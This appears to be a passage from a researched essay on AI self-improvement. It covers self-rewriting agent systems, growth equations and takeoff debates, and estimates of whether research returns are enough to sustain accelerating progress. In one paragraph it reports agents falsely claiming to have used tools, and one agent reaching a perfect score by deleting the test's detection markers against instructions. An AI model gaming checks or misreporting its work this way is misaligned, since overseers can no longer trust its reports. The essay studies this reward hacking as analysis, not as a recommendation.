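For programming tasks, the evolving judge adds a code reviewer's opinion to the ordinary tests. Iacob and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, to compare their system, the Red Queen machine, with a search that uses the Huxley selection rule and fixed judges. With Astra set to low reasoning effort, the original agent solved 68.8 percent of the reserved tasks, the best agent from the fixed-judge search solved 75.0 percent, and the best from the Red Queen machine solved 82.1 percent. The two searches had reached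 similar results at equal cost before the fixed-judge search stopped improving.

Setting Astra to high effort, which lets it think for longer, gave 83.0 percent without any evolved code. The search therefore improved the score about as much as longer thinking did. The two gains overlap, since the evolved agent reached only 85.7 percent at high effort.

The results in other fields depend heavily on the judge. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8 percent of the papers by the fixed-judge system's writer and 40.5 percent of those by the Red Queen machine's best writer. But one reviewer accepted 64 percent of the fixed-judge writer's papers and another accepted 1 percent. For mathematical proofs, the Red Queen machine's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed system. Without the Red Queen machine's own grader on the panel, the prover averaged 4.03 and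 the hand-designed system 4.08.

The human grades that decide which judge wins stay fixed, as do the language models and the search code. A judge can therefore become better at predicting those grades, but the main test does not reward it for being right when the graders were wrong.

### Reaching the model underneath

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve comes closer to improving its own language model. It keeps a population of programs, uses a Gemini model to alter the better ones, and scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people have to supply instructions for the task, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) also says that the user typically provides the evaluator. AlphaEvolve does not edit its own code or weights during the search.

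AlphaEvolve has worked on some of the programs that help to produce Gemini. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data centre scheduling, hardware circuit design and the kernels for matrix multiplication, which are the small programs that do most of a network's arithmetic. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it reported that one such kernel ran 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The kernel must have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

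AlphaEvolve is part of a feedback loop, because it uses Gemini models and helped make training them cheaper. But a cheaper training run does not make the next model better at finding kernels unless the developers spend the savings on making it more capable. People also chose the kernel to optimize and decided whether to use the result.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Adam Zweiger and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that changes its own weights. The model reads a passage and writes training material about it, such as a list of the passage's implications. A standard training routine then uses this material to adjust the model's weights. An outer round of training rewards the model for writing material that leads to better answers. When answering questions without seeing the passage, the model scored 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone and 47.0 percent after training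 on SEAL's material.

In SEAL, the training routine, the questions and the reward stayed fixed. SEAL also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones, a common problem when a network learns one thing after another. Evolutionary methods can also change a model's weights. GENOME, which Zhang and colleagues mention in their preprint on introspection, applies them to a small set of add-on weights instead of retraining the whole model.

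### Why the gains level off

Most of these systems can improve only how they use a frozen model. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave their best SWE-bench agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 50.0 to 59.5 percent without further changes to its code. The original agent scored only 19.0 percent with the same model, so the evolved code still mattered. But on Polyglot, the best agent scored only about one point higher than the original with either of two Claude models. Some changes may mainly compensate for a particular model's weaknesses and so lose their value when the model changes.

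A fixed benchmark sets another limit. An agent that already solves 93.3 percent of Polyglot can gain at most 6.7 points, however much better it becomes at programming. A slightly better child and a much better one also get nearly the same score, so the search has less to guide it. Harder tasks would help, but somebody has to write them and provide a reliable way to mark the answers.

Progress often stops well before the maximum score. Zhang and colleagues say that Self-Refine, in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers, levels off after a few rounds. Code-editing agents get feedback from tests, but they too may run out of changes that a frozen model can easily find.

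Better scores can also come from defects in the test. In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored higher the less often its agents claimed to have used tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect such claims, despite instructions to leave them alone. EURISKO's credit-sharing rule had succeeded in much the same way 40 years earlier.

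A judge can be biased without anyone tampering with it. In the search with fixed judges, Iacob and colleagues found that an evolved reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. A writer guided by such a reviewer could improve its score by becoming more typical of AI writing. The researchers rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier one had accepted. The new reviewer treated the two kinds of paper about equally, but it agreed with the human decisions less often than the more lenient reviewer.

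A system that trains on its own output also risks model collapse, the gradual loss of variety in its training data. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in the original data describes a rare disease, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, the successor cannot learn about it, and neither can any later model trained only on the successor's output. Common facts take much longer to disappear, so average test scores may not show the loss at first.

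Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a very small share of generated data stopped larger training sets from helping. The danger is smaller in programming, because a system can run the generated programs and discard those that fail their tests. This removes mistakes, but it can't restore kinds of program that the model has stopped writing. The Darwin machine and its relatives never train their models, so they avoid model collapse but can't improve the models either.

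### Rewriting the procedure that proposes the rewrites

In the Darwin machine, the agent carries out changes to its code, but a fixed procedure built around o1 decides what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. The meta agent can therefore change how it decides on later changes. The language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

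The hyperagents added features that help with almost any kind of improvement. One wrote code to record scores and show whether they were rising. Another kept notes for its successors. In one note, it recorded that version 66 was accepting 94 percent of the research papers it reviewed. It attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version and set out stricter rules for rejection.

In programming, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin machine. They did much better at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, reaching 71 percent accuracy on papers held back for testing, while the original Darwin machine scored 0. When the researchers rewrote the Darwin machine's fixed procedure by hand to suit the task, it reached 59 percent, which was not significantly different from the hyperagents' score. A hyperagent could therefore roughly match a procedure that people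 had adapted by hand.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested directly whether the meta agents had become better at improving task agents. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robot training, and had them produce agents that grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. For 50 cycles, the meta agents could change the task agents but not themselves. The best graders produced by the original meta agent had a median accuracy of 0, compared with 63 percent for those produced by the evolved meta agents. Transferring only the evolved meta agent, without its task agent, gave 62 percent, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 10 percent.

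This is the clearest evidence in any of these papers that a system got better at making improvements, but the starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain. The first grader failed because it did not give its answers in the required format, not because the language model had no mathematical knowledge. The evolved meta agents did better partly by fixing the format.

By Yudkowsky's definition, this is strong self-improvement of a limited kind, since the gains also improve the improver. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish that the improvement is self-accelerating. In one experiment, hyperagents worked on the same grading task for 200 cycles and changed their meta agents as they went. Those that began with evolved meta agents progressed faster early on, but they finished at 64 percent, compared with 61 percent for those that began with the original, a difference that could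 easily be due to chance.

None of the other systems shows accelerating self-improvement either. The Darwin machine outperformed its fixed improver, but a better improver can find more changes in 80 cycles without the rate increasing. A stronger test would take improvers from several successive generations and give each the same starting agent, the same budget and tasks hard enough to leave room for progress. If self-improvement were accelerating, each generation would beat the one before by a growing margin. The hyperagent experiment compares only two improvers from such a series, the original and an evolved one.

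## How the growth equation changes when the system does the research

The experiments on self-rewriting programs measured improvement but couldn't show whether it speeds up. Growth equations can't prove that either, because they have to assume how research works. But with them we can express "the system takes over its own improvement" as a definite change in a formula and work out how the growth curve changes.

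The usual starting point, as Ord explains, is the equation

dA/dt = kA^p.

A is the system's capability, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, measures how much the speed depends on current capability. If p is 0, the speed never changes and A grows in a straight line. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

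The easiest way to see the shape of the curve is to compare the time each doubling takes. When A is twice as large, the next doubling has twice as far to go, but growth is 2^p times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which gives three regimes:

- If p is below 1, the doublings take longer and longer. With p = 0.5, each takes 1.41 times as long as the last. A still grows without limit, but more slowly than an exponential.
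- If p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
- If p is above 1, the doublings get shorter. With p = 2, each takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into two years. The curve rises towards a vertical asymptote, a date at which the equation makes A infinite.

Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Something outside the equation must take over before the date of the asymptote.

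Growth can be slow even when the exponent is high. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. More people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. Yet for nearly all of that time, growth was too slow for anyone to notice, because k was tiny.

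### Yudkowsky's two claims about the curve

Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially, but Yudkowsky concluded in 2002 that this does not guarantee exponential growth in a seed AI's early stages or rule out faster growth later.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to an investor in bonds. If she spends the interest, her total receipts grow in a straight line, y = mt. If she buys more bonds with it, the equation becomes dy/dt = my, and her money grows exponentially. She owns the same kind of bond in both cases, but in the second she has connected its output to its input. Yudkowsky expected a similar change when AI research starts to improve the researcher. Moore's law was exponential while people did the research, he wrote, and "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once the improving computers were doing the research.

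Yudkowsky argued that a process that feeds back into itself should either peter out, because its improvements fail to yield further improvements, or grow explosively. Progress would stay steady, at a pace people could follow, only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. He called this a keyhole and thought an AI was unlikely to pass through it.

Yudkowsky doubted that mathematics could predict the course of such a takeoff, because real progress includes sudden insights, bottlenecks and windfalls. One reader asked how he could then rule out a moderate pace. Yudkowsky compared the problem to predicting the path of the asteroid Apophis. Astronomers may not be able to predict its exact path, but they can estimate the size of the "keyhole", the small region it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. Another reader objected that in dy/dt = my, the constant m can have any value, so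 the equation contains no keyhole and no line between slow and fast.

Both objections are fair, because the bond equation doesn't include diminishing returns and so can't show how narrow the keyhole is. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, comes closer to the economic problem. It identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

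### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates the effort that goes into improving a system from the difficulty of improving it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, defines optimization power as the effort people or machines put into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance as how hard that is to do. Bostrom calls the takeoff from human level to superintelligence slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

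Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, adapts a simple version of the equation in which some of the effort comes from the system and the rest from outside. If I is the system's intelligence and R the recalcitrance,

dI/dt = (aI + b)/R.

Here aI is the system's own effort, and b is the effort of its researchers and everyone else who contributes. Crossover comes when aI equals b. Long before crossover, outside effort dominates and intelligence grows almost linearly. Long afterwards, growth is nearly exponential if R stays constant.

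Between those extremes the exponent changes as the system improves, so we use a local exponent, p, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when capability rises by 1 percent. Suppose the system provides a tenth of the total effort. If it becomes 1 percent more intelligent, total effort and the speed of progress both rise by 0.1 percent, so p is 0.1. With constant recalcitrance, the local exponent equals the system's share of the effort. At crossover it is 0.5, halfway between the exponents for straight-line and exponential growth, and growth does not change abruptly there.

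Other assumptions about recalcitrance give other curves. If each doubling of intelligence halved recalcitrance, p would approach 2 after crossover and the curve would have a vertical asymptote. Benthall considers the opposite case, in which recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence. Effort and difficulty then increase together, so growth settles to a constant speed even though the system does nearly all the work.

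Benthall believes that recalcitrance would rise steeply, using prediction as his example. A system can't improve on calculations that are already perfectly accurate, or run faster than its hardware allows. It has to learn from the outside world to choose better starting assumptions, and interact with it to get more data. He concludes that these limits rule out an intelligence explosion in a system that only rewrites its own algorithms.

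This shows that the curve must eventually flatten, but not that it flattens soon. For most real problems, perfect calculation is far beyond any computer, so a system could improve a great deal before reaching that limit. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that physical limits would not affect his forecast if they were very high compared with human brains. Benthall's point about data and hardware is stronger, because a system may need both at every stage as it improves, and they may become harder to get long before its algorithms are perfect.

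A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* noted another weakness, that Bostrom's chapter gives no quantitative idea of how much the optimization power would grow or where the crossover would lie. The commenter wrote that projects of all kinds attract more effort as people become interested in them, without coming to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom also suggested that an AI might improve quickly by using spare hardware or by reading what people have written. The commenter thought that developers would probably have exploited both before the AI reached human level, and that each was a one-off gain. Such a gain moves a system further along its growth curve without changing the exponent.

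### Jones's research equation

To say more, we need a formula whose parts people could in principle measure. Several recent models of AI research use one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. In Ord's notation, it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

A is now the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two numbers measure different kinds of diminishing returns.

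The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the work researchers duplicate and the time they spend coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast.

The number β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.45 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of technology reduces its percentage growth rate to 73 percent of what it was. These values of λ and β are illustrative.

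With a fixed human workforce, L is constant and the growth exponent is 1 − β. This is always below 1, so the workforce can't sustain exponential growth. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to population growth, which better technology had made possible. Steady exponential growth in the past is therefore compatible with ideas getting harder to find.

In AI research, A can stand for the efficiency with which a system turns computing power into research labour. If C is the amount of computing power available, then

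L = CA.

A data centre that can do the work of 1,000 researchers could do the work of 2,000 if A doubled. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power is fixed, the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. Ideas are as hard to find as before, and additional researchers get in one another's way just as much. The only change is that better AI now means more researchers.

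In this model, having the system do the research always adds λ to the exponent, so the growth curve should change shape. But the new exponent exceeds 1 only if λ is greater than β. If λ is less than β, growth still slows down, though less sharply than under a fixed human workforce, and it never becomes exponential.

The table below compares two values of β, with λ fixed at 0.6. The first doubling takes one year in every case so that the shapes are easier to compare.

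| Difficulty and workforce | Exponent p | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.45, fixed human labour | 0.55 | 1.37 times | 59 years |
| β = 0.45, AI labour | 1.15 | 0.90 times | 6.5 years |
| β = 0.75, fixed human labour | 0.25 | 1.68 times | 264 years |
| β = 0.75, AI labour | 0.85 | 1.11 times | 17 years |

Exponential growth would take ten years to produce the same increase. With β = 0.45 and AI labour, the asymptote is about ten years away, or ten times the length of the first doubling. The difference from exponential growth is modest at first. After five years, A has grown by a factor of 32 under exponential growth and about 94 under accelerating growth.

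When β = 0.75, growth never becomes exponential, but having the system do the research cuts the time for a thousandfold gain from more than 250 years to 17. A system that takes over its own improvement can therefore change the world even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

### When people and AI systems share the work

In practice, AI systems take over research gradually. We can describe this by adding human labour, H, to the AI labour:

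L = H + CA.

Ord notes that such mixtures are possible to model, and the local exponent follows directly from Jones's equation. Let s be the AI systems' share of the labour, CA/(H + CA). If A rises by 1 percent while H and C stay the same, total labour rises by s percent. This raises the speed of progress by λs percent. The factor A^(1−β) raises it by a further 1 − β percent. Adding the two gives

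p = 1 − β + λs.

This result comes from the model, not from measurements of any laboratory. The formula gives the exponent for human labour when AI systems do none of the work and the exponent for AI labour when they do all of it. In between, p rises linearly with s, so the curve bends smoothly throughout, including at crossover.

Growth begins to accelerate when p passes 1, which happens when s reaches β/λ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.45, growth does not accelerate until the share reaches 0.75, after the crossover at 0.5. If β were 0.2, growth would accelerate from a share of one third, before the crossover, while people were still doing most of the research. If β were 0.75, the required share would be 1.25, which is impossible.

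The table shows how growth changes as the AI systems' share rises, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.45, and the number of people and amount of computing power fixed.

| AI share of labour | A, compared with crossover | Exponent p | Percentage growth rate, compared with crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.61 | 1.89 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.14 | 1.32 |

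The growth rate falls until AI systems do three quarters of the work, because until then ideas get harder to find faster than the additional AI labour can make up for. It then recovers slowly, returning to its crossover level only after A has grown more than elevenfold since crossover. A laboratory that measured only its growth rate around crossover would see progress slowing, although the model eventually leads to an asymptote.

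An actual AI company would probably not see this dip, because it hires more people and buys more computing power every year. Those additions could also temporarily speed up growth in a laboratory where β is greater than λ. A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence that the loop has begun to amplify itself, unless we know how much labour and computing power people added.

The bend also spans a large increase in capability. For the AI share to rise from 10 to 90 percent, A has to grow 81-fold, which is more than six doublings. If each doubling takes a year, the change takes more than six years.

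### Assumptions behind the result

In the mixed equation, AI labour can replace human labour at a fixed rate, whatever the task. This tends to overstate how much human work AI can replace, because a system might write all of a laboratory's code while people still had to decide which experiments were worth running.

Suppose instead that half of the work always needs people, however good the AI becomes. Economists often describe this by multiplying the two kinds of labour, so that L = H^0.5 (CA)^0.5. A 1 percent rise in A then raises total labour by only 0.5 percent, even when the AI is millions of times more efficient than it was. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.45, the exponent stays at 0.85. These values produced an asymptote when AI could replace people entirely, but here they produce a growth rate that keeps falling.

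Fixed computing power is another strong assumption. Research needs computers for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, so adding researchers may help little if they all have to wait for the same machines. But AI companies keep adding computing power, which speeds up research even when the software stays the same.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, so each gain helps at once. In practice, a laboratory may have to wait months for a training run before it can use an improvement.

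A measures efficiency, not intelligence. Doubling it gives a laboratory twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, or the same number working twice as fast. Ord says the model describes a "labour explosion," and suggests treating it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But an asymptote in efficiency wouldn't mean that the system could do everything, because a thousand copies of a researcher might fail at a problem that one better researcher could solve.

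Modelling intelligence itself would mean choosing a scale, and the exponent p depends on that choice. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players, so p is 0. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a fixed opponent by ten. The same progress is exponential if we measure it by those odds, which makes p equal to 1. Efficiency at least has natural units, because we can measure how much computing power a system needs for a given amount of research.

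### How narrow the keyhole is

If computing power were fixed, growth would be exactly exponential only if λ equalled β. Yudkowsky was right that this would be a coincidence. Economists call such a condition a knife-edge. Bostrom's equation with constant recalcitrance meets this condition because it is the mixed equation with λ and β both equal to 1.

But Yudkowsky's keyhole argument was more about the pace of progress than the exact shape of the curve. In a reply to readers, he said that "flatline or FOOM" meant only that an AI would not happen to improve on a human timescale. The equation gives little support for this. With AI labour and a first doubling of one year, the table's cases on either side of the knife-edge take 6.5 and 17 years to produce a thousandfold gain, and people could follow either, at least at first.

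The pace depends on k as well as on p. If the first doubling took a week, the asymptote in the table would be ten weeks away, and if it took ten years, a century away. Yudkowsky treats the pace of a self-improving AI almost as a random draw from all possible speeds, only a small part of which are human timescales. A reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* points out that the starting speed isn't random, because people do the work at first and the AI remains tied to their timescale and economy for some time afterwards. In the mixed equation, too, the pace is practically the same just before and just after crossover. Growth therefore starts on a human timescale, and the question is how many doublings it takes to leave it.

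This reply assumes no sudden jumps, but Yudkowsky describes a case with one, in which an AI suddenly gets hold of far more hardware. According to the equation, if the computing power of a laboratory at crossover, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.45, increases tenfold overnight, research speeds up by a factor of 2.8 and the AI share of labour goes from 50 to 91 percent. This raises p from 0.85 to 1.10, which starts an acceleration that would otherwise have come later.

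With β = 0.75, the same windfall speeds up research just as much, but p rises only from 0.55 to 0.80. The growth rate jumps and then starts to decline again. Extra hardware can get a system past the threshold sooner, but only if the returns to research are high enough for a threshold to exist.

Yudkowsky thought that history made the keyhole even less likely, because neither evolution nor human research seemed to have slowed down. But Jones's explanation shows that steady growth in technology may depend on a steadily growing workforce. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 10 percent a year, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75. For technology to grow at a steady rate, the gain from additional researchers must offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so 0.6 × 10 must equal 0.75 times the growth rate of technology. Technology then grows exponentially, at 8 percent a year, despite strongly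 diminishing returns.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and computing power grows by 10 percent a year. AI labour grows with both computing power and efficiency. If g is the yearly percentage growth in efficiency, steady growth requires 0.6 × (10 + g) = 0.75g, which gives g = 40. The laboratory's exponential growth rate therefore rises gradually from 8 percent a year to 40 percent. This result, which again is only a consequence of the model, contradicts Yudkowsky's remark that it would be odd for Moore's law to stay exponential. Steady exponential growth requires no special coincidence in the model, because it is possible whenever β is greater than λ. He was still right to doubt that we would see "the same curve we do now," since the new growth rate is five times the old one.

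As for the other half of the claim, that a weak self-improver will flatline, Jones's equation can't test it. It always leaves some further improvement to find, so growth may become extremely slow but never stops. No choice of λ and β describes a process that runs out of changes, as a compiler does. Ord points out that other equations easily produce a ceiling. The simplest is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

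which looks exponential at first and levels off as A approaches K. Early growth says almost nothing about where the ceiling is. If K were a thousand times the present level of A, it would reduce today's growth rate by only a tenth of one percent.

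## The condition for self-amplifying improvement and whether it is met

In the research equation, growth speeds up only if the gain from more AI labour outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas. To see why there should be a threshold, we can follow a single improvement. Suppose it leads, once round the loop, to k further improvements of the same size, and each of those leads to k more. (This k has nothing to do with the constant in the growth equation.) If k is below 1, the total, counting the original improvement, is

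1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. A system with k = 0.99 gains a great deal from feedback, but every chain of improvements in it eventually dies out.

Yudkowsky's 2008 example of the first nuclear reactor shows that a small change in k can decide the outcome. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite bricks, many with uranium inside. Each layer raised k a little, because fewer neutrons escaped from a larger pile before they could split another atom. On 2 December the team drew out the last control rod, which had been absorbing neutrons, and k reached 1.0006. The reaction then kept growing until Fermi shut it down. Had k been 0.9994, each stray neutron would have started a chain that ended after about 1,700 neutrons.

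Fermi could predict which layer would make the pile's chain reaction self-sustaining. His team had counted neutrons as the pile grew, and because each source neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, the counts showed how close k was to 1. To make a similar prediction about AI research, we would need to know which quantity corresponds to k and how to measure it.

### A reproduction number for AI research

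Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a number for AI research that resembles the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. His model covers a whole research operation, including its people and computers. He measures capability by how cheaply the operation can do a fixed set of tasks, on a scale where equal steps are equal percentage savings. The number depends on three quantities:

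- *Recursive gain*, a, is how much a small step in capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- *Operational closure*, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives the development pipeline. Some AI-written code fails its tests, some waits for a human reviewer, and some never gets into the next model.
- *Frontier hardening*, σ, is how much the same step lowers research productivity by using up the easier improvements.

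The reproduction number, χa/σ, is the gain in research productivity that survives the pipeline divided by the increase in the difficulty of further progress. Suppose a small step in capability could raise research productivity by 3 percent, half of that gain survives, and the step makes further progress 1.2 percent harder. The number is then 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, and improvements amplify. If only 35 percent of the gain survived, the number would be 0.88 and improvements would fade.

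The AI is equally capable in both cases, so the threshold is not a level of ability. Reaching it also doesn't require removing people from the process. Closure can be high in a laboratory full of human researchers if the laboratory checks and adopts the AI's work efficiently, and it can be low in a fully autonomous system if most of the system's work fails its tests.

Fast progress is also poor evidence that a laboratory has passed the threshold. In Burtsev's basic model, a laboratory that doubles its research effort gets through all improvements faster, including the easy ones, but its reproduction number stays the same.

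A laboratory that has just passed the threshold may look ordinary. If it gets slightly ahead of its expected course, it faces slightly harder problems, so without feedback its lead would shrink, say at a rate of 50 percent a year. If the reproduction number is 1.05 and gains take half a year to come back as better research, his formula implies that the lead grows by about 2 percent a year. At that rate it would take 35 years to double, which is too slow to notice in a chart of benchmark scores.

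The delay matters more when feedback is strong. With a reproduction number of 2, an extra gain can at most double in the time one loop takes, no matter how many researchers or chips the laboratory adds.

Amplification can also end. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit and that progress becomes much harder near it. The added difficulty then outweighs the gain from feedback, and the reproduction number falls below 1 again. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another episode of amplification.

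Finally, several laboratories can pass the threshold together when none has passed it alone. Suppose each of three laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6, and each improvement also leads to 0.3 of an improvement at each of the other two, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Every improvement then leads to 1.2 more in total, but a laboratory that counted only its own improvements would measure 0.6.

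### What the scenarios show

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. He put the limit of the present approach at 1, AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He set AGI to arrive after 24 years without feedback, to match surveys with a median estimate of around 2050. The delay is half a year, and closure rises with capability. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

| Recursive gain | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
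|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Burtsev had no direct estimates of the recursive gain or of how fast the frontier hardens, and chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The results are therefore not forecasts, and the comparisons between rows are more useful than the years. In the model, feedback far too weak to amplify itself still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With a gain of 3, the system is above the threshold only while its capability goes from about 0.11 to 0.30. The amplification ends well before AGI, but the time it saved is not lost.

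In another set of simulations, three laboratories that share most of their advances go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, even though each is below the threshold and they put in 20 percent less effort than in the reference case. Three secretive laboratories at the normal level of effort take 6.1 years. These values are also illustrative, but they suggest that openness policy could matter as much as spending policy.

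### From the reproduction number to the returns ratio

We can't measure recursive gain or closure directly, but people have tried to estimate the reproduction number in the form it takes in the simple research equation. When AI systems do all the research with fixed computing power, a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises the growth rate by λ percent and also lowers it by β percent. So λ is the gain that gets through the pipeline, χa, and β is the hardening, σ. The reproduction number is λ/β, the *returns ratio* r, which exceeds 1 exactly when the growth exponent does. If AI systems supply only a share s of the labour, the number is sλ/β, and s acts much like closure.

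In the last section's example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, so the returns ratio is 0.8. Computing power grew by 10 percent a year, and the chain formula gives AI labour growth of 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50 percent a year. A laboratory with this ratio is below the threshold, so it has to keep buying computers to sustain that growth, but its AI labour still grows five times as fast as it would from the new computers alone.

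### Estimating how quickly ideas get harder to find

David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improvement is unlikely to produce explosive growth. He gives several reasons, including that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks limit overall progress when only some parts improve, and that growth runs into physical limits.

There is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. But the returns ratio r for chips was still high, at about 5, because the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period while research effort doubled just over four times. Thorstad is right that β is above zero, but meeting the threshold depends on whether β is greater than λ.

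For AI software, researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works if both have grown steadily, because the gain from more research must then have just offset the rising difficulty. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, made such an estimate and compared it with earlier ones. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) produced earlier estimates with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Others appear in two 2025 reports that Tom Davidson wrote for the research organization Forethought, one with Daniel Eth and one with Thomas Houlden.

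| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

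Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates are also less independent than the table suggests, since Epoch AI produced half of them and several use the same kinds of data. Two 2025 papers summarize Erdil and colleagues' study of several kinds of software differently. *GATE*, which describes Epoch AI's model of automation and the economy, takes a value of about 1.25 from the study and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in how fast software ideas get harder to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats the study as inconclusive but recommends preparing for explosive growth.

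Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed to get a fixed amount of work out of an AI falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, while staff at leading companies grow by a factor of 2.4. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 1.07. This result is uncertain partly because it depends on how efficiency is measured. His preferred measure is based on the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Alone, it would give a ratio of about 1.4, but it covers only a few models over a short period, so he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency.

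The speed of efficiency gains is particularly hard to estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training phase of small language models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of making a model. If research input triples each year, as the paper assumes, the lowest and highest estimates give returns ratios of 0.4 and 2.1. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, and nobody knows which best represents the work that AI researchers would speed up.

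Research input is uncertain as well. Tadepalli measures it by counting staff, but researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year and counted for half of the input, his ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. All of these figures also describe research done by humans so far, and the ratio may change once AI systems do the work or the easier improvements run out.

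It also matters whether the ratio is just above 1 or near 2. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used Ho and Whitfill's central values, which they give as 1.2 to 1.9, to calculate how much progress would speed up after AI systems had taken over all of the research. They found that it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half, assuming that the ratio stays at those levels and that there are no other bottlenecks.

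### Work that still needs people

Thorstad's bottleneck objection applies even if the returns ratio is well above 1, because people may still have to do some of the work.

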